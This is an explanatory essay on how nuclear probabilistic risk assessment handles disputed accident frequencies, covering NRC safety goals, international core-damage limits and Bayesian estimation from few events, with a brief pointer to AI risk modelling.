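# How nuclear risk assessment handles disputed accident frequencies, and what carries over to AI

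## What an initiating-event frequency is and why experts disagree about it

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complicated facility will have a serious accident and how bad the accident will be. Nuclear engineers developed it for power reactors, which have had too few serious accidents to estimate their frequency by counting them. Analysts instead list the ways an accident could start and develop, estimate how often each would happen, and add up the results.

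Regulators such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use the total, together with older engineering rules, to decide whether a plant is safe enough. In several countries they compare it with a numerical safety goal. But competent experts disagree about some of the numbers that go into the calculation, occasionally by a factor of a hundred or more, and the regulator has to decide anyway. Anyone who sets a numerical limit on danger from AI systems will face the same difficulty. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines a scheme in which developers model the risks of advanced AI and regulators compare the results with predefined limits.

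### How the calculation works

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) write that a PRA answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The analysis begins with an initiating event, the first disturbance in an accident, such as a pipe break, an earthquake, or the loss of the plant's outside electricity supply. For each safeguard that ought to stop the disturbance from growing, analysts work out what follows if it works and what follows if it fails. They draw these possibilities as a branching diagram called an event tree. To find the probability that a particular safeguard fails, they often draw a fault tree, which traces the failure back to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it.

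Take the loss of outside power. A reactor that has shut down still gives off heat, and most plants need electricity to carry that heat away. Suppose that a plant loses its outside supply 0.05 times a year on average. Two diesel generators should then start, and either one is enough. Suppose that each fails to start with probability 0.03, so that both fail about once in a thousand times if their failures have nothing to do with each other. Batteries keep the essential systems going for some hours, and suppose that in one case out of ten the crew cannot restore power before the batteries run down. This accident sequence then contributes

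0.05 per year × 0.001 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year

to the plant's core damage frequency (CDF), which is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the reactor's fuel. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.) These are round numbers for illustration, though the figure for the diesels sits in the middle of the range of 0.01 to 0.1 in the NRC's *Failure Data Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975), part of the first full PRA.

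A real PRA contains thousands of sequences, and the CDF is the sum of their contributions. Siu and colleagues found recent estimates for American plants ranging from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Analysts can also follow the radioactive material out of the reactor to estimate the large early release frequency (LERF), the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that release a large amount of radioactivity before people nearby can be protected.

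Each probability in the chain has to account for what has already gone wrong, which is easy to get wrong. The NRC appendix volume gives the example of two pumps that each fail to start once in a thousand times. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million times. If one maintenance error or design defect can disable both, they could both fail as often as once in a thousand times. So experts can also dispute the probabilities that safeguards fail. The initiating-event frequency, meaning the expected number of such events per reactor-year, is special only because it multiplies everything after it. If an analyst's estimate of it is a hundred times too low, the estimated frequency of every sequence that begins with that event is also a hundred times too low.

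### Chance, and ignorance about the chance

A frequency is an average. At 0.05 losses of power a year, the average gap between losses is twenty years, but any particular twenty years has about a 37 percent chance of no losses and about a 26 percent chance of two or more. At a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year, the average gap is 10,000 years, far longer than any reactor will operate. The number is still useful because it gives the probability of an accident during a reactor's operation, which is about 0.4 percent over forty years.

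Risk analysts call this kind of unpredictability aleatory uncertainty. It is chance variation in whether and when an event happens, and it would remain even if everyone knew the frequency exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the frequency itself, or about which model is right. For example, testing a pump a hundred times gives only a rough estimate of its fixed failure rate, which leaves epistemic uncertainty. The number of failures in the next hundred tests also depends on chance, which is aleatory. More testing reduces only the epistemic uncertainty. Siu and colleagues concede that analysts choose where to draw the line between the two, and ask mainly that analysts state their choice.

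Since nobody knows the frequency exactly, analysts give it a probability distribution. If the 95th percentile of a plant's core damage frequency is 10⁻⁴, the analyst believes with 95 percent probability that the true value is lower. The distribution reflects the analyst's knowledge, so two analysts can hold different distributions for the same plant without either making an arithmetic error.

The usual choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows the familiar bell curve. It suits quantities that people know only to within a factor of something, because it spreads out by multiplication. The median is the value that the true frequency is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The error factor (EF) is the 95th percentile divided by the median, and in a lognormal distribution the 5th percentile lies below the median by the same factor. Two formulas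 give the rest:

σ = ln(EF) / 1.645

mean = median × exp(σ² / 2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve to its 95th percentile. The mean is the average of the possible values, weighted by probability.

Siu and colleagues give a case with a 5th percentile of 10⁻⁶ and a 95th percentile of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The median is 10⁻⁵ and the error factor is 10. Then σ is 2.303 / 1.645 = 1.40, half its square is 0.98, and exp(0.98) is about 2.7. The mean is therefore 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, well above the median, because the few high values pull the average up much more than the many low values pull it down. Wider distributions pull the two much further apart:

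| Error factor | σ | Mean divided by median | Percentile at which the mean falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.6 | 69th |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.7 | 76th |
| 30 | 2.07 | 8.5 | 85th |
| 100 | 2.80 | 50 | 92nd |

An expert who is less sure therefore has a higher mean for the same median. Two experts who agree on the median can still report means thirty times apart if one has an error factor of 5 and the other an error factor of 100.

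### Where the disagreement comes from

Experts disagree little about the frequency of some initiating events because they happen often enough to count. If each plant loses outside power once in twenty years on average, a fleet of a hundred plants has about five losses a year, or about fifty in a decade. Analysts may still disagree about whether a plant on a stormy coast resembles one inland, but the data limit how far their estimates can reasonably differ.

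A break in one of the largest pipes of the reactor's cooling system would cause a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), in which water escapes faster than the plant can replace it. No pipe-break LOCA had ever happened when NRC staff reviewed the evidence in the early 2000s in *10 CFR 50.46 LOCA Frequency Development*. For large breaks in pressurized-water reactors, the more common of the two main types, the existing estimate was 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or one break in 250,000 reactor-years. That estimate was based on a record of 3,362 reactor-years.

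If the estimate is right, the chance of seeing no large break in 3,362 reactor-years is about 99 percent. If the true frequency is a hundred times higher, the chance is still about 25 percent, so an expert who believes the higher figure has no strong reason to abandon it because of this record.

Extreme earthquakes raise the same problem, since written records in much of the United States go back only a few centuries, and a PRA needs the frequency of shaking that may occur only once in ten thousand years or more. Enough dams have failed around the world to calculate a failure rate, but analysts have to judge whether the failure of an old earth embankment is evidence about a modern concrete dam upstream of a reactor.

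Analysts regularly have to make that judgement about which records to count. For boiling-water reactors, the other main type, the pipe-break estimate used only American experience, which came to 710 reactor-years. For pressurized-water reactors, it also included foreign plants of Western design. Pooling makes the record longer but assumes exchangeability, which means that the pooled plants are alike enough for their histories to be evidence about a single frequency. Siu and colleagues accept the assumption as roughly valid for components such as pumps but reject it for whole plants, where the risk depends heavily on the details of design and site.

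When records are too sparse to estimate a frequency, experts use models, whose results can differ more than any two interpretations of the data. Probabilistic fracture mechanics, for example, is used to calculate how cracks start and grow in a given metal under given loads. According to the NRC staff, it is not uncommon for break frequencies from such calculations to differ by a factor of 100,000, and modellers have seldom checked their results against how pipes have performed in service. Similarly, two large earthquake studies of the eastern United States in the 1980s reached very different results for the same sites.

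Another approach is to extrapolate from pipe leaks, which do happen from time to time. Analysts multiplied the observed frequency of leaks by an estimated probability that a leaking pipe goes on to break, which is smaller for wider pipes. But some pipes break without leaking first. At the Surry plant in Virginia in 1986, for example, an elbow in an 18-inch pipe burst after flowing water had worn away the metal. (The pipe carried feedwater, outside the reactor's own cooling circuit, so this was not a LOCA.) Aging is also a problem, because some kinds of cracking take many years to begin and then spread quickly, so twenty years without a break are weak evidence about the fortieth. The NRC eventually put the question to a panel of experts, in a study that it published in 2008.

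A PRA can also leave out accidents entirely. Early PRAs concentrated on reactors running at power. Around 1990 a French study found that core damage during shutdown and low-power operation could, under some conditions, be about as frequent as core damage at full power, and the NRC commissioned studies of two American plants in response. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama similarly led analysts to start building detailed models of fires. Siu and colleagues point out that leaving a scenario out of a PRA does not mean that the analysts think it impossible, but the omitted scenario still adds nothing to the total. Experts who suspect that a PRA omits scenarios will therefore want a wider distribution than those who think it is complete.

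### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The first full PRA, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), had all of these problems. Before the US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began the study, estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's safety advisers, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the commission's staff led the work, which took three years and cost $3 million by the NRC's account.

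The team had fewer than 200 reactor-years of commercial experience from which to estimate how often pipes break, so it looked at naval and experimental reactors, British military information, ordinary power stations, and oil and gas pipelines. The NRC staff explain that the team based its estimate on the pipelines, adjusted for length of pipe, because they had by far the most complete records. Engineers can disagree in good faith about whether these pipelines are a good guide to reactor pipes, which are thick, closely inspected and full of hot pressurized water.

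For each component, the team plotted the failure rates from its sources, drew a range that covered about 90 percent of them, and rounded the ends to the nearest half power of ten. It then treated the ends as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution. The NRC appendix argues that this is precise enough because a risk assessment needs only order-of-magnitude accuracy.

Critics attacked the results, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They also accepted borrowing data from other industries as the best anyone could have done. But they objected to the study's stated uncertainty, which was a factor of 5 for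 the overall probability of a core melt. They were certain that this was too small, though they could not say by how much, and they could not tell whether the probability itself was too high or too low.

Their most telling example concerns control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. The study estimated the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about one time in 10,000. If the three fail independently, the probability is 10⁻¹². If one rod failure in a hundred makes the other two fail as well, it is 10⁻⁶. With no good way to choose between these figures, the study used their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average gives 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher. Nothing about the rods gives a reason to prefer either average, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles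 the mind". They recommended giving bounds in such cases instead of a single best estimate, and carrying the whole uncertainty through to the final result.

The reviewers also objected that the study team had analysed two reactors and applied the results to about a hundred without widening the uncertainty to match. They were not convinced by the team's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. They also criticised the team for reporting medians, which some readers mistook for means, and so thought the predicted failure rates were lower than they were. The reviewers disagreed about whether the study had missed any important accidents. Some thought that unlisted accident sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor at most. One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much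 rarer than the upper limit implied by experience, which was then several hundred reactor-years without one.

The power industry's analysts thought the reviewers were too harsh. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which sets the review beside critiques from the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, argues that the study's numbers were at most a factor of 4 too low, and were more probably too high. This defends the central estimate, which the reviewers had never called too low. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, only that it had understated the uncertainty, and that he believed Rasmussen agreed. The width of the range still affects the mean. If the study's factor of 5 is an error factor, the mean is 1.6 times the median. With an error factor of 30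 and the same median, the mean would be more than five times as high as with a factor of 5.

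## Setting the safety goal first: how acceptable risk becomes a numerical threshold

A PRA estimates how often accidents will happen, but someone must still decide what frequency is acceptable. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public without defining it. For most of the next twenty-five years, regulators approved reactors without directly asking how safe was safe enough, according to the NRC's August 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a presidential commission recommended that the NRC state its safety philosophy more clearly, and the NRC's expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, recommended numerical goals. The committee proposed a trial set in 1980. The NRC's commissioners issued a draft policy in 1982,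 tested a revised version for two years starting in 1983, and adopted the final version in August 1986.

From the start, the committee separated choosing the limits, which was mainly a social and political task, from estimating a plant's risk, which was a technical one. It expected independent estimates of the same risk to differ significantly. If the limit is already settled, two experts whose estimates of how often pipes break differ a hundredfold can at least agree on what each estimate would mean for the plant. In 1994, NRC staff made a similar distinction between risk assessment, the scientific estimate of likely effects, and risk management, the choice of how to respond to them, given social, economic and political concerns.

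### From a neighbour's risk to a limit on core damage

The 1986 policy begins with two goals in words. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual, and its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other ways of generating electricity. Two quantitative health objectives then give these goals a number:

- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
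- For people living within ten miles, the risk of dying from a cancer that the plant causes should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

The commissioners chose the figure of 0.1 percent by judgement, not calculation. They thought it low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern about living there, and they added that a risk above it would not necessarily be significant. The distance is also partly a judgement. The 1983 version used fifty miles for cancer. Ten miles is stricter because the average includes fewer people who live too far away to receive much radiation.

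Both objectives limit the risk to an individual, regardless of how many people live near the plant. A plant beside a city can meet them as easily as one in open country, although the same accident would kill more people. The policy also has no objective for contaminated land, and the commissioners left sabotage out of the 1983 version because they saw no basis for measuring its risk.

White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, sets out how NRC staff get from these percentages to limits on a reactor. They take an American's yearly risk of accidental death as 5 × 10⁻⁴ and of death from cancer as 2 × 10⁻³, which gives

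early death: 0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year

cancer death: 0.001 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year

or about one in two million and one in 500,000. The accident figure dates from the 1970s, when road deaths made up about half of it. By 2022 the rate had risen to 6.8 × 10⁻⁴, largely because of drug overdoses, and it is debatable whether an overdose is an accident to which people are "generally exposed", as the policy puts it. The cancer rate had meanwhile fallen to 1.4 × 10⁻³. With the 2022 figures, the objective for early death would be about a third looser and the one for cancer about a third tighter. These are small changes beside the disagreements about accident frequencies.

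The next step is from a person to a plant. A neighbour's risk of early death is the frequency of each kind of release times the probability that it kills the neighbour, added up over all the kinds. NRC staff simplified this sum with results from a detailed PRA of the Surry plant. They treated every large early release as if it were the worst one in that study, in which the containment building around the reactor fails early and radioactive material escapes before people can leave. A person living nearby would then have about a 3 percent chance of dying soon afterwards. The limit on LERF is therefore

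5 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.03 = 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year

which staff rounded down to 10⁻⁵. For cancer, they assumed that every core damage accident breaches the containment and causes a large release, though only after the neighbours have left. The worst such release at Surry would give a person within ten miles a 0.4 percent chance of a fatal cancer, so the limit on CDF is

2 × 10⁻⁶ / 0.004 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year

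which they rounded down to 10⁻⁴.

The CDF limit leaves a margin below the cancer-risk objective. If a plant has a CDF of exactly 10⁻⁴ and its containment always fails, its neighbours' cancer risk is a fifth of the objective. If the containment holds nine times out of ten and little radioactive material escapes when it holds, the risk is about a fiftieth. So the true CDF could be several times the estimate without breaching the objective, but a hundredfold error would breach it in either case.

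For LERF, rounding gives a factor of only 1.67, and the rest of the margin comes from assuming the worst release. Across the six early releases that White lists for Surry, the chance of death averages about 0.9 percent, weighted by frequency. Dividing the safety goal by that average would have given a limit of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. However, a limit on early releases does not cover the largest single contributor to early deaths at Surry, a release that accounts for 24 percent of the risk but falls outside the early category.

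All of this depends on one plant, its surroundings and its evacuation plans. White, who writes for a group that promotes advanced reactors, argues that the assumptions are cautious enough for any large water-cooled reactor but far too cautious for a very small one, which holds only a tiny fraction as much radioactive material.

### How the NRC uses the limits

None of these numbers is a legal requirement. In 1990 the commissioners decided that PRA results were still too uncertain for numerical objectives to serve as licensing standards, and that staff should use the goals to judge the regulations as a whole. A plant that complies with the regulations counts as adequately protecting the public. William Travers, then the NRC's senior manager, wrote in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001) that the policy was not a regulation but had influenced the guidelines for deciding when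 to require improvements at existing plants. Under those guidelines, an improvement that cuts CDF by 10⁻⁴ or more is clearly substantial, and staff then consider whether it is worth the cost.

The limits matter most when a plant's owner wants to change something, for instance to test a valve less often. Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), sorts such requests by how much they would raise the risk:

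| Increase in CDF (per reactor-year) | Increase in LERF (per reactor-year) | What NRC staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Consider the request, normally without asking for the plant's total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Consider it only if the plant's total CDF is reasonably shown to be below 10⁻⁴, and its total LERF below 10⁻⁵ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Normally decline to consider it |

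A request must pass on both core damage frequency (CDF) and large early release frequency (LERF). Even for the smallest increases, the owner should look for ways to reduce the risk instead if there are signs that the plant's total CDF is well above 10⁻⁴ or its total LERF is well above 10⁻⁵.

Suppose a plant with a CDF of 4 × 10⁻⁵ asks to keep running for longer while one of its diesel generators is under repair, which would raise its CDF by 3 × 10⁻⁶. The request falls in the middle row, and the total stays below 10⁻⁴, so staff would consider it. Now suppose that earthquakes account for 10⁻⁵ of the plant's CDF, and that some experts think damaging earthquakes are ten times as frequent as the PRA assumes. If they are right, the plant's CDF is already 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ and the request fails, so the outcome depends on a dispute about earthquakes that is unrelated to the request.

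This is one reason why NRC staff describe the boundaries as "not definitive" and the numbers as indicative. The calculated frequencies depend on the assumptions and approximations in each model, and a total may combine a cautious estimate for one hazard with an optimistic estimate for another. A sharp line at 10⁻⁵ would separate an increase of 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ from one of 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, a difference far smaller than anyone can measure, and it would tempt an owner to adjust assumptions until the result fell on the right side. Instead, staff and managers examine a request more closely the nearer it comes to a boundary. (Which value from an uncertain distribution to compare with the limit is a separate question. The 1986 policy uses the mean.)

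A change that passes the numerical test must also meet other requirements. It has to comply with existing regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption, and preserve the safety margins in the engineering codes. The owner has to monitor its effects afterwards. The change must be consistent with defence in depth, which means providing several layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one. The layers are a robust plant, systems that prevent core damage, a containment that holds the radioactive material if those systems fail, and sheltering or evacuation if the containment fails too. NRC staff value defence in depth particularly because it gives some protection against failures that nobody has foreseen, which no PRA can include.

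A further rule forbids owners who bundle several changes together from offsetting a higher risk from fairly common events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with a lower calculated risk from rare events such as earthquakes. This stops owners from using the most disputed numbers in the PRA to justify relaxing requirements elsewhere.

The staff acknowledge that they could in theory have let owners drop any measure not strictly needed for adequate protection. They chose to allow only small increases in risk because of the uncertainties, and because new safety problems keep turning up even in a mature industry.

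### Two lines in Britain, and practice elsewhere

The British regulator sets two numbers for each kind of risk, a Basic Safety Level and a lower Basic Safety Objective. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) gives the figures in a survey of national practice. For the risk that accidents at a site kill a person living nearby, the level is 10⁻⁴ a year and the objective is 10⁻⁶ a year. For an accident that kills a hundred people, they are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ a year.

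A new facility should at least meet the level. If the estimated risk is between the level and the objective, the operator must keep reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable, which in British law roughly means until the cost of going further is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Once the estimate is below the objective, the regulator generally stops spending time seeking improvements. Both numbers guide decisions, but the main requirement is the duty to reduce risk.

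This arrangement works fairly well when experts disagree moderately. If one expert puts the risk to a neighbour at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and another puts it at 5 × 10⁻⁵, both estimates lie between the lines, so the operator has the same duty whichever is right. The experts can then discuss which improvements are worth making, and they can often agree on that even when they disagree about the total risk. But the lines are only a factor of 100 apart, so two estimates that differ by that much will almost always fall on opposite sides of one of them. The American advisory committee also proposed pairing a limit with a lower goal in 1980, but the commissioners adopted only single figures.

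Most countries in the survey set a limit on CDF, and many of them ask more of new plants than of old ones:

| Country | Existing plants (CDF per reactor-year) | New plants (CDF per reactor-year) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Japan | 10⁻⁴ | No separate figure | Objective |
| China, South Korea, Romania, Slovenia | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | Objective |
| Hungary | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | Limit |
| Finland | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | Objective for existing plants, limit for new ones |
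| Switzerland | 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ | No separate figure | Limit and objective, both in law |
| Netherlands | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | Limit |

The regulators of Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no such numbers, though Swedish plant owners must choose and justify their own. The Netherlands also limits how often accidents may happen according to how many people they kill. For more than ten deaths, the yearly frequency may not exceed 10⁻³ divided by the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. The limit for a hundred deaths is 10⁻⁷, the same as the British objective. For changes to a plant, Hungary allows no increase in risk, and Switzerland allows increases in CDF only below 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the lowest American boundary.

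Some of this variation arises because countries count different things. One of India's limits, for example, covers only accidents that begin inside the plant. Regulators also define a large release differently, some by the quantity of radioactive caesium and others by whether people would have to move away for a long time. But even regulators who use similar methods have set limits that differ by a factor of a hundred, which would be very unlikely if the limit followed from the science.

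### Did the goal really come first?

The case for fixing the goal in advance is that nobody can then adjust it to suit the estimates. Critics can reply that the people who set the goals already knew roughly what plants could achieve, and the NRC history contains good evidence that they did.

The advisory committee proposed the CDF limit of 10⁻⁴ in 1980, as a goal for large-scale melting of fuel, six years before the final version of the health objectives from which the limit was later derived. It said it went no lower because earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures would make it hard to demonstrate with high confidence that a plant's frequency was much below 10⁻⁴. It therefore set a separate limit on the chance that melted fuel leads to a large release. The nuclear industry's trade association arrived at the same figure of 10⁻⁴ in 1981 by asking for no more than one accident as serious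 as Three Mile Island every few decades across all the reactors it expected. In 1987 the committee was still recommending 10⁻⁴ for "all but a few existing plants", so it must have had some idea of the plants' results. When the NRC reviewed a sample of PRAs in 1990, the plants did better than the health objectives required.

The practice of setting stricter limits for new plants also supports the critics. People who live beside an old reactor value their lives as much as people who live beside a new one, so the tenfold difference makes sense only if regulators take account of what each kind of plant can reasonably achieve.

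The commissioners once proposed a number without working out what it implied. In their 1986 policy, they suggested that a large release should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but they did not define a large release. Staff spent several years looking for a definition. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to serve, and the commissioners let them stop. Four years later, staff proposed replacing the guideline with the LERF limit of 10⁻⁵, which they had worked back from the health objective and existing PRA results. Setting a goal without considering the technical facts can therefore produce a requirement that regulators did not intend.

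Values and facts are therefore only partly separate. The figure of 0.1 percent is a value judgement that anyone can debate without understanding reactors, but the limits on CDF and LERF also depend on factual claims about containments, weather and evacuation, which experts can dispute. There is still a good case for setting goals first. Regulators have good reason to consider what is feasible when they set a limit, because one that no plant could be shown to meet would be useless. The danger is that they will change the limit after seeing a particular plant's estimate, and the American limit on CDF has been hard to change in either direction. By 1990 reactor makers were designing new plants for a CDF of 10⁻⁵, and the commissioners praised them for it but refused to make it the new standard.

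The American goals have been tested less severely than this suggests. No licence depends directly on meeting them, so the NRC has seldom had to choose between upholding its goals and letting an existing plant keep running.

### Part 53 and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

The CDF and LERF limits fit large water-cooled reactors, but companies now want to build other kinds. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a licensing framework for any reactor technology, known as Part 53. NRC staff wanted to include the two health objectives in the rule, which would have made them a licensing requirement for the first time. All four commissioners opposed this and told the staff in March 2024 to remove the objectives. White reports that one commissioner wanted to keep them only as a gauge of safety, as before, while the chair thought that making them the sole measure would be needlessly inflexible. White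 objects that applicants would in effect have to produce a detailed PRA, even where a simpler analysis could show that the reactor was safe.

The version that the NRC published for comment in October 2024 requires "comprehensive risk metrics" instead. An applicant proposes a measure of the plant's overall risk and an objective for it. The NRC must accept the objective and agree that it provides "an appropriate level of safety", but the text gives no number. This weakens the main advantage of setting the goal first, because the company whose reactor is under review proposes the threshold and can do so after seeing its own estimates. How much it weakens that advantage largely depends on whether the NRC holds applicants to the old objectives in practice. The NRC has already endorsed an industry method for licensing advanced reactors under the older rules that uses the same figures, 5 × 10⁻⁷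 and 2 × 10⁻⁶.

In July 2026 Gordon and colleagues reported that the NRC had since adopted a technology-neutral approach to licensing, which measures risk by harm to people outside the plant. Their table of American criteria, from a survey of the position in 2024, still lists the 1986 health objectives and the limits of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵.

The Trump administration's Executive Order 14300 requires the NRC to review all its rules and guidance. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) count more than 25 new rulemakings as a result. The safety goals had not changed by August 2025, when the NRC history described the policy statement as the same as in 1986. The commissioners had rejected the last attempt to revise it, in 2001. Because the goals are in a policy statement rather than in the rules, the NRC could give them more or less weight in its decisions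 without changing the numbers.

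## Estimating a frequency from few events or none

To apply a limit, a regulator needs an estimated frequency to compare with it. For events that have happened a few times or never, American analysts mostly use a Bayesian calculation. They start with a distribution that expresses what they believed before looking at the record, then use the record to revise it. The arithmetic is short, and most of the disagreement is about the inputs.

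### The calculation

Analysts treat initiating events as a Poisson process, which means that the events happen independently of each other at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ per reactor-year, the probability of exactly n events in T reactor-years is

(λT)ⁿ × e^(−λT) / n!

For λ they use a gamma distribution instead of the lognormal. It has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a / b, and it is convenient because updating it produces another gamma distribution. If the distribution before the update (the prior) has parameters a and b, then after n events in T reactor-years the revised distribution (the posterior) has parameters a + n and b + T. Its mean is

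(a + n) / (b + T)

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding *a* events in *b* reactor-years to the observed record. If *b* is large, new data will hardly change the estimate.

Analysts who want the data to dominate often use the Jeffreys prior, with a = 0.5 and b = 0, which amounts to half an event in no time at all. Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist, devised the rule behind it so that the answer would be the same whether one works with the rate or with, say, the average time between events. Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Event Data Sheets* (2017), which supply frequencies for the NRC's own plant models, count three kinds of pipe break at American pressurized-water reactors from 1988 to 2015. The reactors ran for 1,663 reactor-years in that time. The Jeffreys prior then gives these frequencies per reactor-year:

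| Break | Events | 5th percentile | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam line inside containment | 0 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Feedwater line | 2 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Steam line outside containment | 10 | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 6.3 × 10⁻³ | 9.8 × 10⁻³ |

The 95th percentile of the estimated frequency is about three times the 5th with ten events, about ten times with two, and about a thousand times with none.

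### Plants that differ

These figures are calculated as if all the plants had the same rate. To estimate the rate for a single plant, an analyst has to decide how much weight to give the other plants' records.

One option is the constrained noninformative prior, which keeps a mean the analyst trusts, such as the industry average, and is otherwise as vague as possible. A simplified version sets a at 0.5 and chooses b to give the right mean. Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Event Data Sheet* (2007) shows the effect for the loss of a vital AC bus, part of the wiring that feeds a plant's safety equipment. Eight such losses in 966 reactor-years give a mean of 0.0088 a year. The Jeffreys calculation gives a = 8.5 and b = 966, while the simplified constrained prior has a = 0.5 and b = 57. If one plant then has one loss in its next ten years, its estimate rises to 0.022 when the analyst starts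 from the constrained prior, but only to 0.0097 when the analyst starts from the Jeffreys result.

By 2017 the laboratory had dropped the simplified constrained prior because its width made the final core damage frequency (CDF) more uncertain. This is a practical reason but not a very good one, since a wide distribution may accurately reflect the uncertainty. Eight events are enough to estimate the industry average fairly well, but they provide much less information about any one plant.

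Another option, empirical Bayes, estimates from the data how much plants differ. Analysts fit a gamma distribution to the spread of records across plants, then update it with each plant's own record. This needs a fair number of events. For the vital bus, the eight losses happened at eight different plants out of 111, and the fitting procedure failed, probably because the plants' records varied too little. The laboratory then assumed that all the plants had the same rate. The data gave little evidence for or against that assumption, because even if half the plants were three times as prone to such losses as the other half, eight losses would still fall on eight different plants about three times in four, almost as often as if the plants were identical.

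Even when the procedure works, the distribution is sometimes so wide that, in the laboratory's words, "nobody believed" it. The 2017 rule is to use the Jeffreys result instead if the 5th percentile is less than one ten-thousandth of the mean.

### When nothing has happened

American reactors have run for about 4,000 reactor-years without a large pipe break. The Jeffreys prior gives

mean: 0.5 / 4,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year

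95th percentile: 1.92 / 4,000 = 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year

The half event in the first line comes entirely from the prior. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely beforehand, has a = 1 and would double the mean. Only the 4,000 is data, so with no events the mean depends mostly on how long people have been watching. In the Idaho figures for 2017, for example, boiling-water reactors had no feedwater line breaks in 834 reactor-years, and the laboratory's mean for these breaks is 6.0 × 10⁻⁴. Steam line breaks inside containment at pressurized-water reactors had also never happened, but their mean is half as large, only because those reactors had run for twice as long.

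Splitting a category causes a similar problem. If an analyst divides large pipe breaks into ten kinds, none of which has happened, and gives each its own Jeffreys prior, the ten means add up to 1.25 × 10⁻³. That is ten times the figure for the undivided category, although the pipes are the same.

The industry would need 500,000 reactor-years with no large break, or 5,000 years with a hundred reactors, to bring the Jeffreys mean down to one in a million. Yet the experts the NRC consulted mostly thought that large breaks were far rarer than the Jeffreys mean. The laboratory's 2007 figures for these breaks come from the expert panel rather than from a count of events. For pressurized-water reactors, it used a gamma distribution with a = 0.42 and b = 315,800, which has a mean of 1.33 × 10⁻⁶. Adding 4,000 event-free reactor-years reduces the mean to 1.31 × 10⁻⁶, a change of about 1 percent, and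 the panel had already taken much of that experience into account.

The record is also little help in choosing between experts who put the frequency this low. The chance of 4,000 years without an accident is 96 percent if the frequency is 10⁻⁵ a year and 99.96 percent if it is 10⁻⁷. The record is strong evidence only against much higher frequencies, such as 10⁻³ a year, which would make the chance about 2 percent.

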